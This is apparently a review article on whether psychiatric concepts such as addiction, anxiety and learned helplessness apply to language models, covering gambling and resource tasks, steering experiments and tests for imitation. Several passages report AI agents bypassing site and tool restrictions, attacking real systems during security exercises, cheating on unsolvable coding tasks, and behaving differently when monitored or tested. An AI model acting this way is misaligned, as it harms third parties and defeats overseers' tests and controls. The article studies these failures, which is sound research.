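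| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Rounds per game, chosen bets | Money bet per round, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 5.5 | $23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6 | $11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 3.9 | $45 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 27.5 | $18 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 28.5 | $20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 7.7 | $24 |

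Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own bets, but Gemini did so by making a few large bets, while Claude and LLaMA made many moderate ones. A single label such as "gambling addiction" hides that difference.

When models chose their bet sizes, the share of their balance that they staked rose by an average of 58% after a single loss (counting any fall as zero). With fixed bets it rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk, as $10 is a tenth of $100 but a ninth of $90. After a win, the share rose by 28% with chosen bets. The models therefore bet more boldly after both wins and losses, but more so after losses.

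### The freedom to bet again

The gap in bankruptcies also arises partly because larger bets can bankrupt a player sooner. A player who starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, but can lose everything in one round if allowed to bet $100. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a control in which both kinds of game had the same maximum bet. The model had to stake the maximum every round in one kind of game and could stake any amount up to the maximum in the other.

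Three of the models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, played 50 games in each condition. Letting them choose their bets still led to more bankruptcies, by 7 percentage points when the maximum bet was $10, 37 when it was $30, 22 when it was $50 and 45 when it was $70. Bigger bets don't explain the difference. In a larger run with only GPT-4o-mini and a $70 maximum, the model bet just $15 to $20 on average when it could choose, but it kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds.

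The next experiment gave LLaMA one freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt |
|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 bet every round | 2% |
| The model picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks a new bet of up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

Bankruptcies jumped when the model could change its bet after seeing the result. Letting it choose the bet hardly mattered, and neither did raising the maximum bet. In a separate comparison of fixed and revisable bets, the bankruptcy rate rose from 6% to 82% in LLaMA and from 1% to 15% in Gemma. Many of the fixed-bet games ended before the model had bet, but even among the 56 fixed-bet LLaMA games that included a bet, only about 11% ended in bankruptcy.

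Lee and colleagues conclude that revising the bet matters because it lets the model chase losses by raising its bet after a loss. That is plausible, but revision also lets the model keep playing with a smaller bet when the original one has become too risky or too expensive. A game in which the model could lower its bet but never raise it would separate these two effects. If bankruptcies stayed high in that game, the problem would be failing to stop rather than chasing losses.

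Neither explanation comes from Redish's model. *Disordered gambling* points out that the model implies only drugs can cause addiction, since a slot machine cannot chemically force a prediction error.

### Goals that move

A second game tested what happens when a model sets its own goal. In each round, the model could leave with its money or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. The riskiest and safest gambles had the same average loss, so choosing the riskiest over the safest gained nothing on average.

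About 19% of games ended in bankruptcy both when the prompt gave no goal and when it told the model to maximise its reward. The rate rose to 36% when the prompt told the model to set its own target. The increase was 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but close to zero for Gemma.

Much of this behavior could be sensible if the models were pursuing a different objective. Suppose a slot machine player has $100 and wants $300. Betting it all at once gives a 30% chance of success. Betting $10 at a time gives only about an 8% chance, because each additional bet adds to the expected loss. Someone who cares only about reaching the target should therefore take large risks and not walk away with $100. The prompt may have given the models a new problem rather than exposed a fault in their reasoning.

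That explanation fails for models that changed the target, because a target can limit risk only if the player stops on reaching it. Models raised the target during play in about half of the games with a goal prompt, compared with 11% to 17% of the games without one. Counting only targets that the models stated outright lowers these figures to 25–37% with a goal prompt and about zero without one.

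The prompts matter for the main slot-machine results too. Only a quarter of the 32 versions gave both the odds and the payout, so in the rest the model couldn't calculate from the prompt that playing would lose money on average. Half of the 32 also hinted at a hidden pattern, which gave the model a reason to keep playing. Neither point fully explains the results, because the hint added less to bankruptcies than the instructions to set a goal or maximise reward, and every prompt in the three-model control stated the odds and the payout. However, telling the models explicitly to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen bets, so at least part of the problem was the models' objective.

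All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for current ones. The six also differed greatly from one another, and Gemma and GPT-4.1-mini rarely went bankrupt, which is another reason for caution.

### Reading and changing the bet from inside

Lee and colleagues could examine the internal activity of the two open models, LLaMA and Gemma, just before each bet. They removed the part of each bet that the current balance and number of rounds could predict, then tested whether the remaining differences in betting were related to the activity.

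The models' activity predicted their bets only weakly. At the slot machine, it explained 17% of the remaining variation in Gemma's bet sizes (as a share of the balance) and 11% of LLaMA's. A rule fitted to one game failed on another. Gemma's bets became easier to predict when the prompt told it to set its own goal, with the share of variation explained rising from 6% to 15%. Someone monitoring an agent could treat such a signal as a reason to look more closely, but not as a diagnosis.

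To test whether changing a model's internal activity would change its bets, the researchers compared rounds in which the model had bet unusually much for its situation with rounds in which it had bet unusually little. They calculated the average difference in activity and added this pattern while the model was deciding. Both models, Gemma and LLaMA, then bet a larger share of their balance. Removing the pattern lowered the share by 3.7 percentage points in Gemma and 5.2 in LLaMA. Adding the pattern that best predicted the bets had no such effect, so a pattern that predicts risky betting well may be useless for controlling it.

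An earlier attempt to intervene on a single layer of the network had failed. The researchers chose the group of six layers where the intervention worked best, which may exaggerate the effect. Gemma's patterns carried over to other games in seven of ten tests, one fewer than the researchers had required in advance.

The experiment shows that something inside the models helps set bet size, but not why they bet. A model that misjudged the odds, one chasing a target and one trying to recover a loss could all share the same final step of betting more. To separate them, an experimenter could build one pattern from bets made just after losses and another from equally large bets made just after wins. If the first pattern raised bets only after losses, that would be better evidence of loss chasing.

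### Losing track of a balance

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models a goal for which more was explicitly worse. The models had to keep a quantity near a target of 100, as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each of 100 steps, the model chose how much to add, and a random change then moved the quantity up or down. The model received a point for each unit it added, but it lost 10 points for every unit between the quantity and the target whenever they were more than 10 units apart.

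GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly managed this with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often managed for a while and then let one grow far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15, 20, 25 and 30 units to the second quantity in successive steps. By step 99 it was adding 325, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. That step earned 325 points and incurred a penalty of 109,840.

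In another task, more of each resource was always better, but each further unit was worth less than the last. Claude had ten units per step to divide between two resources. It soon put all ten into the first and kept doing so, ending with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. Its last ten units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 in the second resource. By then it was also losing 460 points per step for the imbalance.

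A misspecified reward within the task can't explain either failure, because the scoring favoured the behaviour the researchers wanted and the models received each gain and loss separately at every step. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have left the models with a tendency to maximise, or to add scores together as if a high one could make up for a low one. They also suggest that the models were copying their own recent actions.

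Copying would explain the first run well, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence to continue. In a third task, GPT-4o mini kept cycling through the amounts 2, 3 and 4 even after the resource it was harvesting had reached its maximum. This resembles the repetition that a long record can sustain more than it resembles addiction. The models didn't need the record to do the task, so an experimenter could remove it to test whether copying caused the runaway. If the runaway continued, a tendency to maximise would be a more likely explanation.

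The study ran each of two older models ten times per task. Some runs went well from start to finish. The study gives examples of failure but no overall rates, so it shows that language models can pursue a quantity far past its target, but not how often they do.

### Unintended actions outside the laboratory

In games, the experimenter decides what counts as a good outcome. Real incidents usually involve a rule as well as a goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites. Claude submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data, or bypassed the limits of one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed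 Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

An agent that gets past a restriction may be able to stop but care too little about restrictions, or think that this one doesn't apply to it. The action looks the same in both cases.

An assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how to investigate the difference. It covers more serious incidents, in which models doing security exercises attacked real systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first concluded that the models had believed the systems were simulated, largely because they had written this in their reasoning. It later withdrew that conclusion as too strong.

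Its researchers restarted the models from points within the original sessions and edited the evidence they saw. One model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, which suggests that a wrong belief about permission had played a large part. Another model had repeatedly stated that everything was a simulation. Stronger signs that the systems were real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief explained its actions poorly. It seems to have given possible harm some weight, but too little compared with finishing the task.

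Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise. But an agent's objective can be wrong without being secret or strange, if the agent values an ordinary task too highly relative to everything else.

### Separating the three causes

Suppose the coding agent needs data that a website gives only to registered users, and it finds a way around the registration. An experimenter can copy the agent just before it uses the workaround and run the copies many times in a simulated version of the site. Some copies get a clear message that the user and the website forbid the workaround. Others learn that the user has cancelled the task and no longer wants the data.

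| Cause | If the workaround is clearly forbidden | If the task is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective (the data matters more than the rules) | Continues | Stops |
| Wrong belief about permission | Stops | Stops |
| Persistence after the goal has lost its value | May stop or continue | Continues |

The copies must be able to report the message correctly and must have an easy way to stop. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, a model attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

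Cancelling the task is a form of outcome devaluation, and it works only if it removes what the agent is pursuing. An agent trained to seek a high score may carry on after the user loses interest because it still expects someone to score the result. It would look persistent but still be pursuing its real goal. The experimenter should therefore also tell some copies that nobody will score the work. If they stop, they had learned the wrong objective. If they agree that the data and the score are both worthless but still fetch the data, persistence is the better explanation.

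*Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) describes experiments in which drug users kept responding for a drug they said they valued little. In the paper's model, decisions take place at several levels, and the drug gradually raises its own value at the lower, habitual levels while its value at the most abstract level stays low. This fits an agent that correctly explains why it should stop and then doesn't. But the model depends on how dopamine signals pass from one level of the brain to the next, and similar behaviour in a language model wouldn't show that it has anything like this mechanism.

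Redish's prediction about price suggests a more specific test for addiction. The experimenter could penalize the workaround, for example by making it take longer or lose points, and measure how quickly copies of the agent from different stages of training give it up. If the designers misspecified the reward, a fully trained agent should respond to the penalty the same way however much longer it trains. If the agent has the fault Redish described, the penalty should deter it less after each further success.

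The hardest case is an agent whose belief about permission depends on its goal. In the Anthropic assessment, new copies of the model that saw single results from the session, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. The same comparison would work for the coding agent, using a copy with no task to finish that reads the website's terms and judges whether they allow the workaround. If the copy concludes that they don't, but the agent in the middle of the task concludes that they do, clearer terms may not be enough, because the task is distorting how the agent reads them. The developer would then also have to change how much weight the agent gives to finishing the task.

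## Ruling out imitation and other explanations

A coding agent that keeps fetching data nobody wants may write that it knows the work is pointless but cannot stop. People with OCD describe their compulsions in much the same way. A language model's training text includes such first-person accounts of illness, along with clinical textbooks and the questionnaires that psychiatrists use. The model can therefore produce the signs of a disorder by imitating such text, without the fault that causes those signs in people. Animal experiments don't have this problem, because animals can't learn symptoms from written descriptions.

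### GPT-4 after a trauma story

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard 20-item anxiety questionnaire. The model rated statements such as "I am tense" from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much so), so the total could range from 20 to 80. In people, a total of 37 or less indicates little or no anxiety, and 45 or more indicates high anxiety.

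In one condition, GPT-4 received only the questionnaire. In another, it first received a first-person story of about 300 words describing a traumatic event. In a third, it received the story and then a relaxation exercise before the questionnaire.

| Text before the questionnaire | Average score | Range across texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | |
| Trauma story | 67.8 | 61.6 (road accident) to 77.2 (military) |
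| Trauma story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise written for chatbots) to 54 (winter scene) |

The exercises reversed a little under two-thirds of the rise. Neutral texts raised the scores less than any story did and lowered them less than any exercise did.

Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor for the scores and don't suggest that GPT-4 felt anything. They still treat the fall as an effect of relaxation, and propose adding calming texts to conversations to keep models from behaving worse after emotional content. But GPT-4 answered each item in response to a separate prompt that repeated the story. No mood could carry over from one answer to the next, so any change in its answers came from the text of the prompt.

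### Asking other models to predict the result

Schulz and Scheuber's simpler "extrapolation explanation" is that GPT-4 may have given the answers that its training text makes likely after a story about an ambush. They propose testing this by asking outsiders who know the literature to predict the result. Human experts could do this, but other language models were trained on the same literature and cost less.

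The experimenter first decides what to measure and how close a prediction must come to count as a match. The experimenter then gives at least two forecasting models the story and a description of the questionnaire, and asks each to predict what a healthy adult would score after reading the story and, separately, what a language model would score. The experimenter repeats the request in several wordings and asks each forecasting model whether it recognizes the study, since one that does might recall the result instead of predicting it. Finally, the experimenter runs the experiment many times and compares the observed changes with the predicted ones.

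The forecasters must not come from the developer of the model under study. If a copy of GPT-4 predicted GPT-4's scores correctly, it might just be producing the same answer to a reworded question, because it has the same weights. If the copy failed, it might be because models are poor at predicting themselves.

If the forecasters expect a rise of 35 points and repeated runs of the experiment differ by about 4, an observed rise of 37 is what a well-read outsider would expect. The experiment then can't show whether the model had anything like anxiety. A rise of only 5, if it kept recurring, would need another explanation, which researchers could start looking for inside the model.

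Schulz and Scheuber applied the procedure to the anxiety experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three said they did not know the study. They correctly predicted that anxiety scores would rise after the trauma stories and fall after the relaxation texts, and by how much, but they did not get the score for each individual text right.

The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 was imitating an anxious person or had a process like human anxiety, because its answers would match the forecasts in both cases.

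The forecasters did not predict two of the results. In the original study, GPT-4's score also fell after a neutral text, a vacuum-cleaner manual, but this did not recur when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on four newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score repeatedly fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecaster had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to study that model's internal workings, not as evidence of relief, because a forecast can be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a model's sensitivity to wording.

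### The told copy

A forecaster can read a story but not the changes training has made to a model's weights, so Schulz and Scheuber propose a different test for faults that persist after a fresh start. They take the model from before the training and put the training examples, or a description of the training, into its context. They call this version a told copy.

Suppose a developer trains the coding agent on thousands of tasks in which tests often failed at first and passed on a later attempt. The trained agent reruns failing tests in every new conversation, and someone suggests this is a habit acquired in training. The told copy is the untrained version, which reads records of those tasks and then gets the same failing test. If it reruns the test as persistently as the trained agent, reading the records is enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment gives no reason to think that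 training produced anything more. If it doesn't, training had an effect that reading the records does not have.

The second conclusion needs a check, because a small model may be unable to use any description. The experimenter might tell the copy about a programmer who saves every file twice and see whether it can act on that description. Even if it can, the evidence is weaker than a failed forecast, because reading something in context and learning it through training can have different effects, whether or not the training produced anything like a human habit.

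A study of fear shows why how a state arises can matter. Schulz and Scheuber describe the study, in which Olsson and Phelps made people afraid of a face in one of three ways. Some people received a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups reacted alike when the face was clearly visible. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told no longer reacted. A questionnaire has the same weakness as the test with the visible face, because being told is enough to produce the response. A better test for a machine would measure something that text about the disorder does not describe, such as how fast the machine learns.

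### Language models as stand-ins for patients

Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues make the strongest case for such experiments in a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They used written scenarios to induce what they called emotional states, such as sadness and anxiety, in several language models, then lowered the models' ratings of those states with a mindfulness exercise. They proposed using language models to study mental disorders and to pilot psychological treatments before trials in people.

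Their argument rests on an analogy with animals. A rodent model of schizophrenia helps researchers study the processes behind the disorder, even though the rodent may not have delusions. Likewise, a language model need not suffer to be useful. Unlike with rodents or patients, researchers can return the model to its starting state and try again, and no patient has to undergo an untested treatment. TU Dresden, where the project was based, presents the method as a complement to existing research.

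The analogy is weak in one important respect. A rat that becomes passive after inescapable shocks did not learn to do so from descriptions of passive rats, but Wekenborg and colleagues acknowledge that their models might be following expected narratives. In their data, the mindfulness text also more than halved the ratings of models in which they had induced no emotion, so some of the apparent treatment effect may be a direct effect of soothing text on the ratings.

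Schulz and Scheuber would keep treatment pilots on language models but treat them as forecasts of how patients will respond, which researchers can check against trials in people. A clinic could screen twenty versions of a breathing exercise on a language model and test the best two on volunteers. That might save time even if the model has no state resembling anxiety, as long as its rankings usually match the volunteers' results. But the better text predicts the model's response, the less researchers can learn from that response about the process behind a disorder.

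### Characters, questionnaires and damage

Schulz and Scheuber want a study to exclude several explanations, including extrapolation from text. Under their alternatives criterion, a change in a machine counts as evidence of a human process only if nothing else explains it. They take the idea from neuropsychology, where a low score on a memory test can reflect poor concentration or deliberate failure. A tester therefore looks for independent signs of these other causes. For example, someone who scores far below 50% on a two-option recognition test probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

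A model may also behave strangely because it is playing a character, or persona, that it learned from text. Training can bring out a persona without naming one. Schulz and Scheuber cite a reasoning model that mentioned personas such as DAN more often in its reasoning after it was rewarded for giving incorrect advice. Users invented DAN to make chatbots drop their safety rules.

An experimenter can test in two ways whether an agent is acting out a persona. One is to tell an ordinary copy of the model to play the character and see whether it behaves the same way. If a copy told to play a suspicious employee refuses to share files just as the agent under study does, the agent may only be in character. The other is to find the internal feature associated with the character, remove it, and see whether the strange behaviour continues.

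A questionnaire designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Its items should correlate with each other as they do in people, its scores should agree with behaviour, and the scores should have room to move. GPT-4 averaged 77.2 after the military story, so its score could rise by less than 3 more points.

The answer format can also distort a score. A questionnaire might have ten anxious statements and ten calm ones, with agreement with a calm statement lowering the total. A model that answers "very much so" to everything would score 10 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 50, which would count as high anxiety on the scale that Ben-Zion and colleagues used. Changing the order of the options would show whether the model favors a position, and comparing its answers to the calm and anxious items would show whether it agrees indiscriminately. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested every order of the options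 and reworded the items, but neither step helps determine whether the trauma story itself made anxious answers likely.

Changing a model's weights or internal activity may damage it generally, so a model that makes gloomy choices may have become worse at choosing anything. Milano and Marocco (2026) checked for this in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*. They trained three versions each of two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on 1,000 everyday situations with four possible responses each. One version learned to pick responses typical of depression, another paranoid responses, and a third, for comparison, healthy ones.

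The models gave only the number of the response they chose, but training also changed how they completed sentences. Milano and Marocco measured this effect on both personal openings such as "I feel" and factual ones such as "The capital of France is" to see whether training had damaged the models generally. They report that the depressive and paranoid versions answered differently from each other, which is hard to explain by uniform damage.

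Imitation remains possible, however. The models wrote only digits, but the responses they learned to choose included lines such as "I'll just bring everyone down anyway." These lines describe a depressed person, and training on a thousand such choices could strengthen that character. Comparing the depressive version with the healthy one may also exaggerate the change, because training may have made the healthy version unusually cheerful. One model's healthy version completed "I feel" with "grateful" 40% of the time.

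### A model that suspects a test

Martin Orne found that people in experiments can produce the result they think the experimenter expects. A language model may likewise detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour, either by hiding a fault or by showing one that would not appear in normal use.

This possibility has become harder to dismiss. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let overseers follow what an AI system is doing are weakening. According to a Chinese-language summary of the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), one finding is that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

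Anthropic has tried to measure such suspicion with tools that read a model's internal activity. Investigators used these tools to examine each transcript of an automated behavioural audit, and a judge model then scored test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Researchers would need to know both to correct a test result for awareness.

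An experimenter could present the same task in two forms, one resembling the agent's ordinary work and the other obviously an evaluation. If the coding agent reruns its failing test equally often in both, suspicion of being evaluated probably isn't the cause. If it does so only in the obvious evaluation, the symptom may never appear in ordinary use. Some models will suspect an evaluation however realistic the task is, and for those, researchers could try to raise or lower the suspicion inside the model without changing the text.

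A model's written statements about being tested are unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack uninvolved real people during a security exercise. In simulated replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has written that nothing is real. Likewise, if a model seems deluded or compulsive in a test, its written claim that the situation is not real is not enough to dismiss the behaviour.

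### Matching one theory and not its rivals

A change that passes all these checks may still not correspond to any particular disorder. Schulz and Scheuber's correspondence criterion requires the results to match one theory of the human disorder and not competing theories. The history of learned helplessness shows why resemblance to a disorder is not enough to establish that correspondence.

In the 1960s, Seligman and Maier gave electric shocks to dogs in pairs. One dog in each pair could switch the shock off by pushing a panel. The other dog's panel did nothing, and that dog got the same number of shocks as its partner, each just as long. The next day, the dogs that had been able to switch off the shock learned to escape one by jumping over a low barrier, while most of their partners did not.

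The original theory was that the partners had learned that nothing they did mattered. A later theory held instead that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that the dogs in control had learned to overcome it. Both theories predict the same behaviour in every experiment of this kind, so decades of further experiments could not distinguish between them.

Amat and colleagues tested the two theories against each other in 2005 by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended their shocks by turning a wheel. According to the original theory, a rat that controls its shocks learns nothing harmful, so silencing the region should make no difference later. According to the new theory, the region suppresses passivity. The silenced rats still learned to turn the wheel, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control.

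A machine study needs a similar experiment in which the competing theories predict different results. If the state comes from text, the results must also be ones forecasters would not have predicted. The proposed devaluation test for agents, which silences the pathway from cue to response, follows this pattern. A match would show that the theory's mechanism is enough to produce the symptom in that machine. Studies of patients would still be needed to determine whether their symptoms arise in the same way.

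This is a high bar because psychiatry's theories are well described in print, and well-read forecasters will predict most of the behaviour those theories imply. Schulz and Scheuber accept that for language models the decisive evidence will usually have to come from internal interventions, such as silencing a pathway, which few current models allow. They also concede that their rule can reject a true match and that nobody has measured how often it would.

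### The audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber rated all 43 studies on the three criteria. The studies most often met the cause criterion, which requires that a particular history changed the machine.

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

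(No alternative explanation applied to one study.) No study met all three, and none fully met even the second or the third.

No study of a machine trained on text used a forecast or a told copy to test the extrapolation explanation. That explanation did not apply to nine of the 43 studies, either because the machine had never seen text or because researchers had altered its internals while giving every version the same input. In 12 of the 13 studies whose data pointed to an alternative, a description, an instruction or a change of wording was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. The slot-machine study has a related weakness, because its models wrote most about hidden patterns when the prompt suggested there might be some.

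Three studies tested a theory of a disorder against a rival. Fradkin and colleagues compared two explanations of disorganised speech in psychosis, and neither fitted their results on its own. Chalmers and colleagues compared reward-based theories of depression with the theory that it comes from lost connections between neurons, but they counted symptoms afterwards instead of working out in advance what each theory predicted. The third study is Schulz's experiment on helplessness.

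Two language models rated the studies in this audit, first Claude Opus 5.5 and then, independently, GPT-6 Astra. No person has checked their ratings. The models put 41 of the 43 studies in the same broad class but agreed less about the alternatives criterion, which requires more judgement. Because they may make the same mistakes, their agreement shows that the rules are fairly clear but doesn't show that the ratings are right. The search also probably missed machine-learning studies, because they seldom use psychiatric terms.

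The forecast has been tested only once, on the anxiety experiment, and other questionnaire results may be less predictable. For most of the language model studies, then, imitation remains a possibility that nobody has checked, but the audit does not show that the effects were imitation.

### Changing a model from inside

If researchers alter a model's internal activity and leave its prompt alone, the prompt cannot explain the change in behaviour. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* uses this method to test the network theory of mental disorder, according to which symptoms cause one another. Guilt may lead to low mood, low mood to hopelessness, and hopelessness to more guilt, until the person is trapped in the cycle.

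The researchers looked in 12 open models for internal features corresponding to six symptoms of depression and six of mania. They then had each model answer the same 30 questions about such symptoms in each of 50 rounds. As context for each question, the model saw only the other 29 questions and its answers to them from the previous round. During the first 25 rounds, the researchers artificially strengthened one feature, such as guilt. Other depressive features also became active, and many stayed active after the researchers stopped.

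The persistence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was working normally again from round 26 and only the text of its earlier answers could have kept the state going. The extrapolation explanation predicts that a model that reads 29 gloomy answers will write another. The design does rule out the model copying its previous answer to the same question, because it never saw that answer.

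The effects on decisions are better evidence, because they occurred while the researchers were changing the model's internals. When they strengthened a feature for negative bias, the model helped others less and was more aggressive and deceptive. The prompt stayed the same, so it can't explain these changes. But the feature came from sentences expressing the symptom, and strengthening it could have made the model imitate a character who talks and acts that way.

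The researchers reply that "persona" is too vague to test. That is a fair objection when the word is used loosely, but the two tests for a persona described above are specific enough, and the study ran neither.

In a further experiment, they activated one symptom or several in a model and then told it to respond normally. Models with several active symptoms resisted the instruction more. The researchers argue that a mere tendency to stay coherent would have produced the opposite, because text expressing one symptom is more coherent than text expressing several. This is debatable, because guilt, low mood and hopelessness together make a more recognisable picture of depression than guilt alone, and that picture might be harder for a model to stop imitating. The extra resistance grew with model size, which would fit both a network of symptoms and a better grasp of how depressed people write.

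In 2026, Honarmand and colleagues induced anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure in rewarding things, in a model by intervening on its internals. According to Schulz and Scheuber's summary, the model kept its skills but made different choices. The intact skills are evidence against general damage, and because the prompt was unchanged, extrapolation from it can't explain the different choices. A persona still could, because a character who no longer cares about rewards would also choose differently while remaining competent.

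### Copies with and without control

A third approach lets the state arise from what happens to the model, without describing the state anywhere. Schulz (2026) repeated the dog experiment with pairs of identical copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*.

In each game, a copy chose A or B twice. For one copy of each pair, choosing B then A earned a reward 90% of the time, and any other sequence earned one 10% of the time. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. After 512 games per copy, Schulz cleared the prompt, so only the weights carried over, and trained both copies on a version of the game with different letters.

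The copies that had controlled their rewards learned the new game faster than their twins without control in all eight pairs. The difference was modest. On average, they improved by 0.04 rewards per game more than their twins. Copies that had learned from no rewards did about as well as the twins, so lack of control had done little harm, and the advantage came mostly from having had control. The later theory of helplessness predicts this result, whereas the original theory predicts that lack of control would harm the twins.

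A simpler explanation was that the copies in control had more practice at choosing B then A, which they did in 99% of their games, compared with 15% for their twins. Replaying the choices of a copy in control to one that received no rewards gave the latter much of the same benefit. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten choices and received the same number of rewards. One copy was rewarded for a particular sequence of choices, while the other's rewards were unrelated to the choices. The first copy learned a later task faster in all 16 pairs.

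Together, the experiments rule out different amounts of reward, different practice and anything left in the prompt as explanations. They also don't use questionnaires. Schulz did not test a copy that was only told about the history, so a description of the same history might have a similar effect. Repeating the experiment on a network never trained on language would rule out more, because such a network has no characters to imitate.

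The link to human helplessness is also remote. The dogs without control failed to escape, and the theory matters to psychiatry because depressed people may give up in a similar way. Schulz measured how quickly a small network learns a button game, and the result doesn't show that a model without control would stop trying.

### Modelling a disorder and finding a fault

A researcher who says that an agent models compulsion has to rule out imitation, because an agent that merely imitates descriptions of compulsion in its training text can't show what causes it in patients. But an engineer who borrows a psychiatric test only needs it to pick out agents that malfunction, and it may do that whether or not those agents share any mechanism with people.

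The anxiety questionnaire could work this way. Ben-Zion and colleagues cite earlier research in which anxiety-inducing prompts made a language model's answers more biased. If high scores reliably came before biased answers, an operator could have the model answer the questionnaire in a copy of a long conversation and clear the context when the score was high. It would not matter that other models could have predicted the score, but the operator would need to show that the questionnaire gave better warning than searching the conversation for violent stories.

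*Breaking Bad* (2026) comes closer to a working example. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside a language model that corresponds to a task going badly, then changed the pattern's strength while the model worked on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Subtracting the pattern reduced cheating on one task from 97% to zero, and adding it raised cheating on another from 41% to 87%. The part of the pattern related to mood had the strongest effect, but the researchers distinguish the result from mere desperation. The pattern seemed to affect how long the model kept making honest attempts.

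An engineer could use this finding without deciding whether the model was in distress or whether its state resembled a human one. But the finding supports an intervention more directly than a diagnosis. To use the pattern as a warning, the engineer would also need to know how often it appears before cheating and how often in honest work. Strong versions of the intervention are also risky, because they made the model overlook its own failures.

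Imitation still matters when an engineer chooses a remedy. If an agent withholds files because it is playing a suspicious employee, starting a new conversation should be enough if a long conversation led it into that role, but not if training strengthened the character. In neither case would it help to treat the agent as if it had misjudged the evidence about its user.

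## Judging whether a diagnosis is reliable and useful

An engineer can use a psychiatric test on an AI without assuming that people and machines share a mechanism, but the test still has to be reliable and useful. Repeating it on the same agent should give the same result, and two people who examine the same failure should choose the same label. Its positive results should be correct often enough to act on. Most importantly, the label should help someone choose a repair. Computational psychiatry has had trouble meeting these standards in people, and there is much less evidence about machines.

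### Whether a fitted model returns the right numbers

Many computational tests report the parameters of a model fitted to a person's behaviour, such as a learning rate or the weight the person gives to evidence. Before trusting these numbers, researchers should check that the fitting procedure can estimate them accurately. In this check, called parameter recovery, they simulate participants with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated behaviour, and see whether the estimates match the known values.

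Recovery would fail, for example, if a researcher recorded only how much a single log changed the confidence of the coding agent that was 90% sure its program worked. Every simulated agent whose weight on the evidence (β) is twice its weight on the prior (α) would end at 50%, so the fitting procedure could not tell these agents apart. Adding the test that starts from even odds would let the procedure recover both weights.

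In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) ran this check on models of five common tasks that 548 members of the public had completed online. Most correlations between the true and recovered values were above 0.75. The lowest was 0.46, for reward sensitivity in one of the tasks.

### Whether people get the same score twice

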